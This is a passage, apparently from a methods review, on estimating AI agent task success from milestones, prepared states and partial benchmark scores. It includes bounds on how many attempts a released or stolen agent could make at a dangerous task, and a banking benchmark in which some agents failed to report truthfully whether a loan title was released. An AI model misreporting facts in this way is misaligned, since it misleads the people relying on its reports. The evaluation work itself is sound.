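The weights are 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and they add up to 1 over an infinite list. They therefore form a valid probability distribution over the expert's choices, but they don't measure how often the agent would have made progress by itself. If every message would work and the expert takes the first, the estimate is still halved.

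The "double then double" task shows the effect most clearly. The agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete attempts, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is 100% halved eight times.

Højmark and colleagues compare the method to importance sampling, a standard technique that simulates the events of interest more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the excess. The correct weight for a message is its probability under the agent acting alone, divided by its probability under the expert's selection. When almost every message at a step makes progress, that ratio is close to 1, but the method's weight can never exceed 1/2.

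They also argue that no other conversion from bits to success rates would work. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but barely changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, but their success rates still differ, so no formula based only on the number of bits can give the right rate for both.

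With three runs per task and 16 messages per step, expert best-of-N gave estimates below both measured success rates on all ten tasks. Under final-answer grading, its estimates were too low by an average of 55 percentage points, four times the average gap for the milestone estimate. They would have been even lower if they had included runs in which the agent failed even with expert help.

Their proposed replacement is the expert completion ratio. The expert looks at ten messages at each step, counts how many make progress, and continues from the best one. If nine of ten make progress, the step contributes about 0.9, so trivial steps barely lower the estimate. The estimate for double then double was 98.4%, close to the measured 96%. On other tasks the estimate was far too low. It was 24% for freon volume, where the measured final-answer rate was 91%, and 37% for the scavenger hunt, where the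 measured rate was 79%. The average error over the ten tasks was 20 points, much smaller than for expert best-of-N but larger than for the milestone estimate.

Two of the method's assumptions bias its estimate in opposite directions. It treats an attempt as failed if the agent sends a message that makes no progress, which lowers the estimate because agents often recover from such messages. It also treats the best message as typical of all those that make progress, which raises the estimate by making later steps look easier than they would usually be. The net bias may change as agents get better at correcting their own mistakes.

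### Evidence from newer agents

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with newer agents. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should make this comparison routinely. They audited nine studies, not including Højmark and colleagues' experiment, and found only one that multiplied step success rates to predict success on a whole task, which was synthetic.

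They express the result of such a comparison as

$$\Gamma=\ln\frac{\text{milestone estimate}}{\text{measured success rate}}$$

which is positive when complete attempts do worse than the milestone estimate and negative when they do better. Under final-answer grading, $\Gamma$ was −0.70 for the scavenger hunt and −0.49 for freon volume. Peng and colleagues warn that a value different from zero doesn't reveal the cause, and that the ratio becomes unstable when either probability is close to zero.

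*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication, and it uses prepared states. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 chains of about three related bugs in real Python projects. The agent either attempted each bug in a codebase that already contained the correct fixes for all the earlier ones, or worked through the chain and inherited its own changes. Averaged over the models and three ways of managing their context, the success rate per bug was 58.9% with the correct earlier fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own changes.

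Prepared states overestimated joint success on whole chains by less than the preceding result suggests. When agents started each bug with the earlier bugs correctly fixed, they solved every bug in 20.0% of chains. Since these were separate attempts, that figure is in effect a milestone estimate in which the product is taken within each chain and then averaged across chains. When agents worked through each chain continuously, they completed 17.0% of chains, so $\Gamma$ is only about 0.16.

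The per-bug rate fell so much more because the agents kept going after a failure. If an agent fails to fix the first bug, the second becomes harder, which lowers the average per-bug rate. The chain rule excludes these later attempts because it uses only those in which every earlier fix worked. Cubing the 36.5% per-bug rate for a three-bug chain would predict that agents complete about 5% of chains, less than a third of the actual figure.

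The three-point difference is also uncertain. For a single model and configuration, the standard error of a 20% success rate over 100 chains is four points. Averaging 21 combinations reduces this error, but by less than if each had used different chains. For GPT-5.5 with summarized history, continuous work did better, at 25% compared with 23%. That difference of two chains out of 100 could easily be luck, though Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix leaves useful context behind.

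Their examples show how prepared states can make an agent look more capable than it is. In one chain, the official fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent had made the right change for the later bug. An evaluator who started the agent on the later bug from the official fix would not see this failure.

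*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast for 12 models on 98 software development milestones. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from a clean copy of the project, and no higher than 38% when they built on their own earlier work. These scores are averages that give credit for partial progress. Like the per-bug rate in the chains, they also include milestones that agents attempted after earlier failures, so the gap doesn't measure the error in a milestone estimate.

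The most extreme form of a prepared state is a correct history before every action. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) scored models from such histories before and after extra training on examples. All of the models improved at producing the next message, but when they had to build the history themselves, nearly all the workflows that required tools still failed. Success rates from correct histories can help show what a model has learned, but here they were badly misleading about whether it could complete a whole task.

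One reason may be that models do worse after their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, and that models made more errors when their context contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, though letting a model reason before answering reduced it. This effect can't bias a milestone estimate if success requires every step to be correct the first time, because an attempt that can still succeed has no errors in its history. It matters when an agent can recover from mistakes, because the prepared state then leaves out mistakes that many successful attempts would contain.

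In some tasks, a state that researchers prepare is practically the same as one the agent reaches itself. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. The prompt gave the strategy, so the position before each move is known exactly if all earlier moves were correct. The researchers could therefore test a random sample of moves and use the success rate per move to forecast the cost and success of the full run. The error rate per move stayed stable as they added disks. Researchers would find it much harder to reproduce a codebase that an agent has been editing for hours.

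Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, come closest to testing whether stage success rates carry over from one set of states to another. They compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a household simulation. One had learned from demonstrations, and the other had further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. They recorded how often each version reached a state exactly two actions from finishing, then restarted both versions from copies of the states that either had reached. The version with reinforcement learning reached such states about six times as often, and it also finished more often from the same states.

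Using the stronger version for the last two actions therefore helped more when it had also done the earlier part. Liu and Qian predicted most of this effect from the arrival rates and from completion rates measured on a separate set of states, which neither version had reached by itself in the test. This is encouraging for the use of prepared states, but only two actions remained, and the simulation could verify that every state was solvable. Over a longer final stage, differences in the agent's history have more time to affect the outcome.

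## An evaluation with no successes: what the record can certify

Højmark and colleagues could check their estimates because agents completed most of the tasks fairly often. Milestones are most useful when agents never complete the task, but sometimes an agent also fails at every stage. In Phuong and colleagues' evaluation, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made ten attempts at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". They started each stage from a prepared state, without human help, and each model failed all forty attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make after its release before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They got 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if it keeps its progress.

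### Two upper limits from forty failures

Suppose first that the forty failures had been complete attempts. With a success rate of $p$, all forty fail with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 2.5%, as in the rule of three but at 97.5% confidence, gives the upper limit:

$$1-0.025^{1/40}=8.8\%$$

Now take the real record, with ten failures at each of four stages. If the attempts are independent, the probability of forty failures is

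$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{10}$$

The upper limit on the whole task is the largest product $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ for which this probability is still at least 2.5%. To find it, write $u_i=-\ln(1-p_i)$. The condition becomes $u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4\le \ln(40)/10$, and the logarithm of the product becomes the sum of the terms $\ln(1-e^{-u_i})$. Each term is concave, so for a given total of the $u_i$ the sum is largest when they are all equal. Every stage then has a success rate of 8.8%, the same number as before, and the product is

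$$0.0881^4\approx 0.00006$$

This is 0.006%, or one in 16,600. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) traces this kind of worst-case calculation to Buehler's 1957 paper on the product of two success rates.

An evaluator could also calculate a separate limit for each stage and multiply the four. Ten failures in ten attempts give a limit of 31% per stage, and the product is 0.9%. This limit is valid but 150 times higher than the one calculated from all forty failures together, because it allows all four rates to be at their limits at once. If they were, the chance of forty failures would be one in 2.56 million.

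The limit of 0.006% is about 1,460 times lower than the limit of 8.8%, although both are based on forty failures. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that the stage success rates multiply. Suppose that a hidden factor decides every attempt in a series, as in the example from the section on bias, and that it is favorable in 8.8% of series. The agent passes all four milestones whenever the factor is favorable, so its success rate on the whole task is 8.8%. If each of the forty test attempts belongs to its own series, they all fail with probability 2.5%, so the record doesn't rule out this success rate.

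Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, prove the result about component tests from the section on bias. They have in mind software such as reactor protection systems, where engineers may be able to test only one component at a time. For a system that fails only when all its components do, $N$ failure-free component tests give an upper limit on its failure probability of

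$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

at confidence $1-\alpha$, whatever the dependence between components. For milestones, passing a stage takes the place of a component failing. With $N=40$ and $\alpha=0.025$ the formula gives 9.2%, a slight overestimate of the exact 8.8%. The division of the tests makes no difference either, so forty failures at one milestone and none at the other three would give the same limit.

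An evaluator may believe that the rates multiply without being certain of it. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, treat this situation for two software channels, using an assessor's probability that the dependence between them is "not worse than independence". As a rough example, suppose the evaluator is 99% sure that the rates multiply, and estimates the success rate at 0.006% if they do and 8.8% if they don't. The average is 0.094%, nearly 16 times the lower figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include in their bounds a related doubt about whether repeated tests of one system are independent.

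### The prior and the number of milestones

Phuong and colleagues' Bayesian calculation also multiplies stage success rates, and it needs a prior for each of them. With their uniform prior, ten failures give a stage an average success rate of 1/12. Four such stages give the task

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\right)^4=\frac{1}{20{,}736}$$

A fifth milestone with ten failures would lower the estimate twelvefold, to one in 248,832. Part of that reduction comes from the prior rather than the data. Before any attempt, the uniform prior gives every stage an average success rate of one half, so the task starts at one in 16 with four milestones and one in 32 with five.

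In the next table, the total stays at forty failures and only the number of milestones changes. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Upper confidence limit (97.5%) | Average with uniform prior | Average with Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 82 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 in 129 | 1 in 484 | 1 in 1,764 |
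| 4 | 10 | 1 in 16,600 | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 234,256 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 in 276 million | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 430 million |

For the four-milestone task, changing the prior changes the average by a factor of 11. Under a third prior, all four stages share one unknown success rate, which is uniformly distributed. The average is then about one in 149,000, because all forty failures count against that one rate.

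The number of milestones matters even more. With forty milestones and a single failure at each, the confidence limit would be below one in $10^{42}$, which is too low to believe. An agent that fails at forty consecutive small steps probably has one problem, such as not knowing how to use the terminal, rather than forty unrelated ones. Fixing that problem would raise many of the success rates together.

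Phuong and colleagues reported an upper credible bound for the task of just under one in 2,700, or 0.037%. It is higher than the average of one in 20,736 because an upper bound has to allow for a product much larger than its average. It is also about six times the confidence limit of 0.006%, but the two numbers can both be right because they mean different things. The credible bound describes what to believe given the prior and the data. The confidence limit means that if the true product were any higher, forty failures would have had less than a 2.5% chance of happening. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare the two for this reason and because Phuong and colleagues' bound is for one complete attempt, while their own is for a whole series.

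### What a failed attempt erases

A released or stolen agent can try more than once. Suppose it can make $B$ attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and that all $k$ milestones have the same small success rate $p$. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk depends on how much progress a failure erases.

Under full reset, every failure returns the agent to the beginning, as when a mistake costs it the server it was working on. It has to pass all $k$ milestones in a row. There are about $B$ places where such a run could start, so the chance of completing the task is about

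$$Bp^k$$

Under full retention, a failure costs only the attempt itself. The $k$ successes can fall anywhere among the $B$ attempts, and there are about $B^k/k!$ ways to place them, which gives

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first risk. With four milestones it multiplies the second by 16.

These are approximations for rare success, but the same counting gives upper bounds that hold for any number of attempts from $k$ upwards and for unequal stage success rates:

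$$\text{full reset: }(B-k+1)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{full retention: }\binom{B}{k}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

Under full reset, a run of $k$ successes can end at attempt $k$, $k+1$ and so on up to $B$, which makes $B-k+1$ possible runs. Each succeeds with probability at most $\prod p_i$, and the chance that at least one of them does is no more than the sum. If checkpoints divide the milestones into $a$ segments, and a failure erases only the progress within its segment, the number in front of the product is

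$$\binom{B-k+a}{a}$$

For the Gemini record, the product is at most one in 16,600, so its coefficient can be no more than 166 if the risk is to stay below 1%. Under full reset, that allows 169 attempts. A single checkpoint after the second milestone reduces the limit to 20. Under full retention, the formula allows nine attempts, but an exact calculation allows ten, because at the worst-case rates the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

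The figure of 169 is slightly too cautious because the formula treats every attempt as a possible start of a run, although the agent uses some attempts on the second or a later milestone of runs that then fail. A more exact calculation raises the number to 185. It required a computer-assisted proof because equal stage success rates are not the worst case, and a program that searches for bad combinations could miss a worse one. For 185 attempts, four equal rates of 8.8% give a risk of 0.9955%, while a slightly unequal combination that is also compatible with the record gives 0.9979%.

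Li shows how reporting the result of such a search can go wrong. In the example, a system needs both of its components to work, and the components have passed six out of six and eight out of eight tests. At 90% confidence, the data support a reliability of at least 68.1%. A search that stopped too early could report 72.3%, and the procedure would then be right less than 90% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues avoid this by dividing all the combinations compatible with the record into about 1.28 million boxes and calculating an upper bound on the risk in each. All the bounds are below 1%, and a separate program rechecked every box. At 186 attempts, equal rates already give a risk above 1%, so no better calculation could extend this certificate.

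Under the same assumptions, forty failed stage attempts are also enough to certify 166 complete attempts, each of which starts at the first milestone and ends at its first failure. Without milestones, certifying that many independent complete attempts at a total risk of 1% would take about 61,000 failed complete attempts.

The next table shows how the certified number changes with the record and the permitted risk. The full-reset numbers come from the simple formula.

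| Change to the record or the permitted risk | Attempts certified, full reset | Attempts certified, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 10 |
| 5 failures per milestone | 15 | 6 |
| 20 failures per milestone | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 failures per milestone | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 milestones, 10 failures each | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones, 10 failures each | 222,455 | 31 |
| Permitted risk of 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

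Doubling the failures at each milestone roughly halves the worst-case success rate of each stage, which lowers the product of the four rates by a factor of nearly 15. The certified number of attempts rises about 14-fold under full reset but only doubles under full retention. Going from four milestones to six adds 20 failures and raises the full-reset number more than a thousandfold. If the agent keeps failing, an evaluator who assumes full reset and divides the task finely can therefore certify almost any number of attempts.

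### When the certificate applies

The certificate holds only if the agent in use can reach the goal only by passing every milestone in order. A failure must also erase as much progress as the reset rule assumes. An agent that loses its server but keeps the password it found there hasn't gone back to the beginning, and the true limit may be closer to 10 attempts than to 169. The first condition is doubtful too, since most of the underestimation in Højmark and colleagues' experiment came from successes that bypassed milestones.

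The next attempt's chance of success must also be no higher than the stage success rate that the evaluator tested, whatever has happened so far. The agent may have a memory, change its strategy or get advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chances above that rate. In the example with the hidden factor, each milestone has a success rate of 8.8% from a fresh start, but after one success the next is certain. The agent has an 8.8% chance of completing the task in its first four attempts under either reset rule, although the certificate's upper bound is less than 1%.

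This condition can also fail if the agent learns from its mistakes. An agent that reads an error message may do better on its second attempt, and ten fresh starts from the same prepared state cannot measure that improvement.

The certificate also depends on the transport assumption, that prepared states are at least as favorable as reached ones. If a prepared state confuses the agent, for example because the files contain someone else's partly explained work, ten failures may reflect that confusion more than the difficulty of the stage.

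Finally, the evaluator must fix the number of attempts at each milestone before seeing any results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that Phuong and colleagues did this. The Yanambaka Venkata rule allows a certificate only when there are no successes, so an evaluator who would also have published one after one success in forty attempts needs a different calculation. For these reasons, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present the 169, 185 and 10 as conditional on the model, not as findings about Gemini.

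### Dividing attempts among milestones

The allocation rule in the section on variance gives more attempts to harder stages, but an all-zero record doesn't show which stages are harder. The best plan is then usually to divide the attempts equally. For a fixed total, the upper limit on the product is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_1n_2\cdots n_k}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of failures at stage $i$, and this is smallest when the $n_i$ are equal. If the forty failures were divided into 25, 5, 5 and 5, the limit would be 0.017% instead of 0.006%. Leaving one milestone untested and spreading the forty over the other three would give about 0.07%.

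Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that dividing the tests equally is best under full retention for any number of attempts. Under full reset, equal division is best only in the limit of many attempts and rare success. With two milestones and three attempts, for example, the agent can still succeed after one failure at the first milestone but not after a failure at the second. The first is therefore a slightly smaller obstacle, and at success rates of 10% it should get 48.65% of the tests.

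Dividing tests equally among milestones can be wasteful when a task has checkpoints. Suppose three milestones form one segment, in which any failure erases all progress within it, and a fourth forms a segment by itself. If each has a success rate of 1%, an agent with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly pass the single milestone at least once, but it has only about a 0.1% chance of passing the other three in a row. Further tests of the single milestone therefore hardly affect the limit on the whole task, and its share of the tests should approach zero as the number of attempts grows. With only enough attempts to average about two successes at the single milestone, it should get about half as many tests as each of the others.

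The reset rule also determines how many tests an evaluator needs for a certificate. With four milestones, the required number of failures grows with the fourth root of $B$ under full reset, but in proportion to $B$ under full retention. To certify a million attempts at a risk of 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

If stages may depend on each other in any way, a different allocation is best. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) shows how to find it by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. The resulting limit depends on the smallest number of tests in any group of components whose joint failure brings down the system. For an agent, such a group corresponds to a route, a set of milestones sufficient to complete the task,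 so the method can handle several routes if the evaluator knows them all.

Their example has five components, which can be read as milestones in a task with four routes to success: milestones 1 and 2, milestones 2 and 3, milestones 1, 3 and 4, or milestone 5 alone. With 20,000 tests, the best plan gives 4,000 each to milestones 1, 2 and 3, 8,000 to milestone 5, and none to milestone 4, so each route has 8,000 tests in total. If every test fails, the task's success rate is at most 0.037% at 95% confidence. Dividing the tests equally would give milestone 5 only 4,000, and because it is a complete route by itself, the limit would double.

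## Benchmark records: partial scores and completed tasks

When every attempt at a task fails, the completion record supports little more than an upper limit on the success rate. Most agent benchmarks also check every attempt at several points, so the same attempts give both a partial score and a completion rate. The partial score is usually much higher, and it sometimes ranks the agents differently.

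*HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 135 simulated hospital administration tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, about 12.6 each, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. GPT-5.4, running on OpenAI's computer-use software, had the highest subtask success rate, 82.8%, but completed only 26.7% of the tasks. If subtasks were independent and equally hard, it would have completed about 9% of tasks of average length. The actual rate is almost three times as high, so the agent's failed subtasks must cluster in some of the tasks.

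Easy subtasks raise the partial score without bringing an agent much closer to completion. A quarter of the subtasks only check that the agent found a piece of information, and every agent passed at least 83% of these. GPT-5.4 on the benchmark's standard software passed 83.0% of them but completed 8 of the 135 tasks.

The gap is also large in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 82 tasks that a research intern might do. Twenty combinations of model and agent software attempted the tasks. In failed attempts, the agents passed 52% to 66% of the checks on average, depending on the combination. Wang and colleagues conclude that the strongest agents had "almost solved the problem" when they failed.

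Whether a high partial score means an agent nearly completed the task depends on which check it missed. In one task, an agent reviews a paper whose experimental results all end in the same digits, a sign that somebody made them up. Most agents criticized smaller flaws and overlooked the fabrication. They passed several checks but failed at the main purpose of the task, and more of the same work would not have corrected that failure.

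Two other tasks from this benchmark show that completion rates can differ widely even when the average share of checks passed is the same, in this case 45%. In one task, which asks whether a paper exaggerates its results against a baseline, 45% of the combinations completed the task, so every combination passed either all the checks or none. In the other, one combination in 20 completed the task.

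### Telling apart agents that almost always fail

Partial scores are most useful when completion rates are all close to zero. In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Mac computers, including on 140 tasks that involve several applications. Each of these tasks has two to seven checkpoints, and the partial score is the fraction passed. Two versions of the UI-TARS model each completed two of the 140 tasks (1.4%). The larger version had an average partial score of 12.9% and the smaller one 8.9%, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that the larger one is better.

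The right baseline for this comparison is 4.9%, not zero. Two other models could not produce commands in the format that one agent framework required, and they stopped after a single step. They still scored 4.9% because some checkpoints only test whether the agent left existing files and settings alone. The larger UI-TARS model scored 8 points above that baseline, and the smaller one scored 4 points above it.

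The difference may still be luck. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the four-point gap is 1.7 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 140 tasks are four variants of each of 35 original tasks. Each model completed two tasks, so only the scores give any evidence about which model is better.

In the running example, we can calculate how much a partial score helps. Suppose a second agent repairs the script one time in 10 instead of one time in 20, and both agents solve the problem one time in 20 after a repair. The second agent is then twice as likely to complete the task. To make the expected difference between them equal two standard errors, an evaluator needs:

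| Measure | First agent | Second agent | Attempts needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 0.25% | 0.5% | about 4,780 |
| Average partial score | 2.6% | 5.3% | about 230 |

Comparing two agents by partial score takes about one twentieth as many attempts as comparing them by completion. But one agent can repair the script twice as often as the other and complete the task no more often, as in the opening section. About 240 attempts per agent would still show a difference in partial score. An evaluator would be wrong to read this as a difference in completion, and more attempts would make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

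Benchmark designers can tie the partial score more closely to progress by making some checks depend on others. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on websites, counts a check as failed if any check it depends on has failed, so an agent can't get credit for a later step after failing an earlier one that it depends on.

This brings back the problem of successes that bypass a milestone. To complete a task, the agent must pass every check, including those on its actions. One task requires the agent to read a particular chat history before it writes a file, so an agent that learned the same facts elsewhere could write a correct file and still fail. Kerboua and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model review many of the cases that the automatic checks reject.

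### When the two rankings disagree

A partial score counts missed checks, while a completion rate counts attempts with at least one miss. Suppose every task has $k$ equally weighted checks, $s$ is the average partial score, $c$ is the completion rate, and $m$ is the average number of checks missed in a failed attempt. The average number of misses per attempt is $k(1-s)$, and it is also $(1-c)m$. Therefore

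$$c = 1-\frac{k(1-s)}{m}$$

The limits from the section on bias are the cases $m=1$ and $m=k$. An agent can miss fewer checks than another agent and still complete fewer tasks if its misses are spread over more attempts.

This happened in the hospital tasks. The next table combines the published success rates for each type of task and subtask. The first two agents used their developers' own computer-use software, and the other two used the benchmark's standard software.

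| Agent | Missed subtasks | Failed tasks | Misses per failed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 297 | 86 | 3.5 | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 245 | 99 | 2.5 | 26.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 715 | 114 | 6.3 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 427 | 119 | 3.6 | 11.9% |

The counts are approximate. For GPT-5.4 they imply a subtask success rate of 85.6%, slightly above the published 82.8%, which was presumably averaged differently. GPT-5.4 missed fewer subtasks than Claude but failed 13 more tasks. Gemini missed about 290 fewer subtasks than Kimi but failed five more tasks. That five-task gap could easily be chance, so the table doesn't establish that Kimi is better at completing tasks. Still, Gemini's large lead on subtasks gave it no visible advantage in completing tasks.

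The same caution applies to other reversals. In the research benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks third of ten models on checks and seventh on completion, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks fourth on checks and second on completion. Their completion rates differ by 5.7 points, about one standard error.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested each of four models eight times on 50 simulated banking tasks. Half the tasks included a simulated colleague who answers questions and changes instructions. On the 25 tasks without the colleague, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438) but completed the task in fewer of its 200 attempts (77 against 84). The paper gives enough detail to trace this reversal to particular mistakes.

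Gemini's lead on the score comes from near misses. It earned partial credit in 28 attempts, averaging about 0.91, while Claude did so in only four. Half of Gemini's near misses came from two tasks. In one, an equipment loan task, seven of its eight attempts overwrote a review note and lost a fact about an earlier review. These attempts averaged about 0.93. Whether 0.93 or zero is fairer depends on how much the bank needed that note.

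Failing a mandatory requirement in this benchmark sets the score to zero, so most failed attempts get no partial credit. On the tasks without the colleague, 92% of attempts scored either 0 or 1. The partial score is therefore about as noisy as the completion rate, with 95% intervals of about the same width. Unlike the completion rate, it supported the conclusion that GPT-6.1 Sol was ahead of Claude on these tasks, because the gap between them was 20 points in average score and only 13 in completion.

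Partial scores can also depend more on the grader than completion counts do. On the tasks with the simulated colleague, Claude led Gemini by 0.538 to 0.510 when GPT-6.1 Sol was the grader, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Claude was the grader. Claude had the most completed attempts under both graders, and the graders agreed about completion in 98.6% of attempts. The 95% interval for each average score extends more than 0.1 on either side, so neither grader's results established a leader.

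In one of the banking tasks, the agent has to divide the proceeds of a truck sale correctly and report truthfully whether the bank has released the title. It can succeed at each part in separate attempts without doing both in the same attempt.

| Model | Correct division | Truthful title report | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
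| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Grok completed the task most often, although Claude and Gemini both had higher average scores across the two parts. GPT-6.1 Sol must have got both parts right in two attempts, but both times the amount it used to pay off the truck loan differed from the approved amount. Eight attempts are too few to rank the models, but they do show that high success rates on both parts don't guarantee a high completion rate.

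### Multiplying the parts

An analyst who has only the component rates might multiply them. We can test this on two criteria in the banking data. For every attempt without the simulated colleague, the graders recorded whether the agent reached an acceptable decision and whether it completed the required actions.

| | Actions complete | Actions incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accepted | 401 | 173 | 574 |
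| Decision not accepted | 14 | 212 | 226 |
| Total | 415 | 385 | 800 |

The decision was acceptable in 71.8% of attempts and the actions were complete in 51.9%. Both were true in 50% of attempts, compared with the 37% expected if they were independent. After an acceptable decision, the agents completed the actions 70% of the time, compared with 6% otherwise. Some of this dependence comes from pooling easy and hard tasks, since an easy task raises both rates.

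The chain rule uses the 70%. The decision works fairly well as a milestone here because only 14 of the 415 attempts with complete actions (about 3%) bypassed it, far fewer than in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer a similar test for robots. Its simulated benchmark, Mind2Act World, has ten tasks that mainly require memory and reasoning, ten that mainly require precise movement, and ten that require both. The strongest agent succeeded in 52.7% of attempts at the memory tasks, 39.0% at the movement tasks and 12.0% at the combined tasks. The combined rate is lower than the product of the other two, 20.6%, which independence would seem to predict.

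But these are three different sets of tasks, and the comparison has errors in both directions. The memory tasks also require the robot to grasp and place objects, so their 52.7% already reflects some movement failures. Multiplying by the movement rate counts those failures twice and makes the prediction too low. The combined tasks are also longer, with demonstrations averaging 99.6 seconds, compared with 58.5 for the memory tasks and 23.9 for the movement tasks. They can require several decisions and several difficult movements, in which case multiplying just one rate of each makes the prediction too high.

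The result is therefore not evidence for or against independence. Huang and colleagues warn that differences between the groups can't be used to identify failures of combination, and they leave matched experiments to future work. Such an experiment would use three versions of the same combined task. The robot would receive the correct decisions in the first, receive reliable movements in the second, and have to supply both in the third.

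### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

An earlier dispute about language models also centered on multiplication across steps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tests on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

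Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Many of the tests used exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others, then its exact-match score is

$$q^L$$

| Accuracy per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
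|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A series of models whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 99% would seem unable to pass the 20-token test until late in the series, and would then improve very quickly.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that some of the apparent zeros came from test sets too small for a plain count to pick up rare successes. With more questions, the smaller models got some answers exactly right.

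Exact match may still be the right measure, even if its curve is steep, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. A smooth score per token isn't enough to forecast exact matches, because the forecast also depends on how errors are related to one another. Scoring doesn't explain every jump in performance either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their general prediction error fell below a certain level, even with a continuous score.

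### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organization that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, whatever it has already done. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. With a constant hazard, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

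$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute.

This fits the idea that a long task consists of many small steps and that failing any of them ruins the attempt. But the evidence comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show when in an attempt the agent failed. The success rate could fall with length in the same way if every failure happened in the first minute and longer tasks had harder beginnings.

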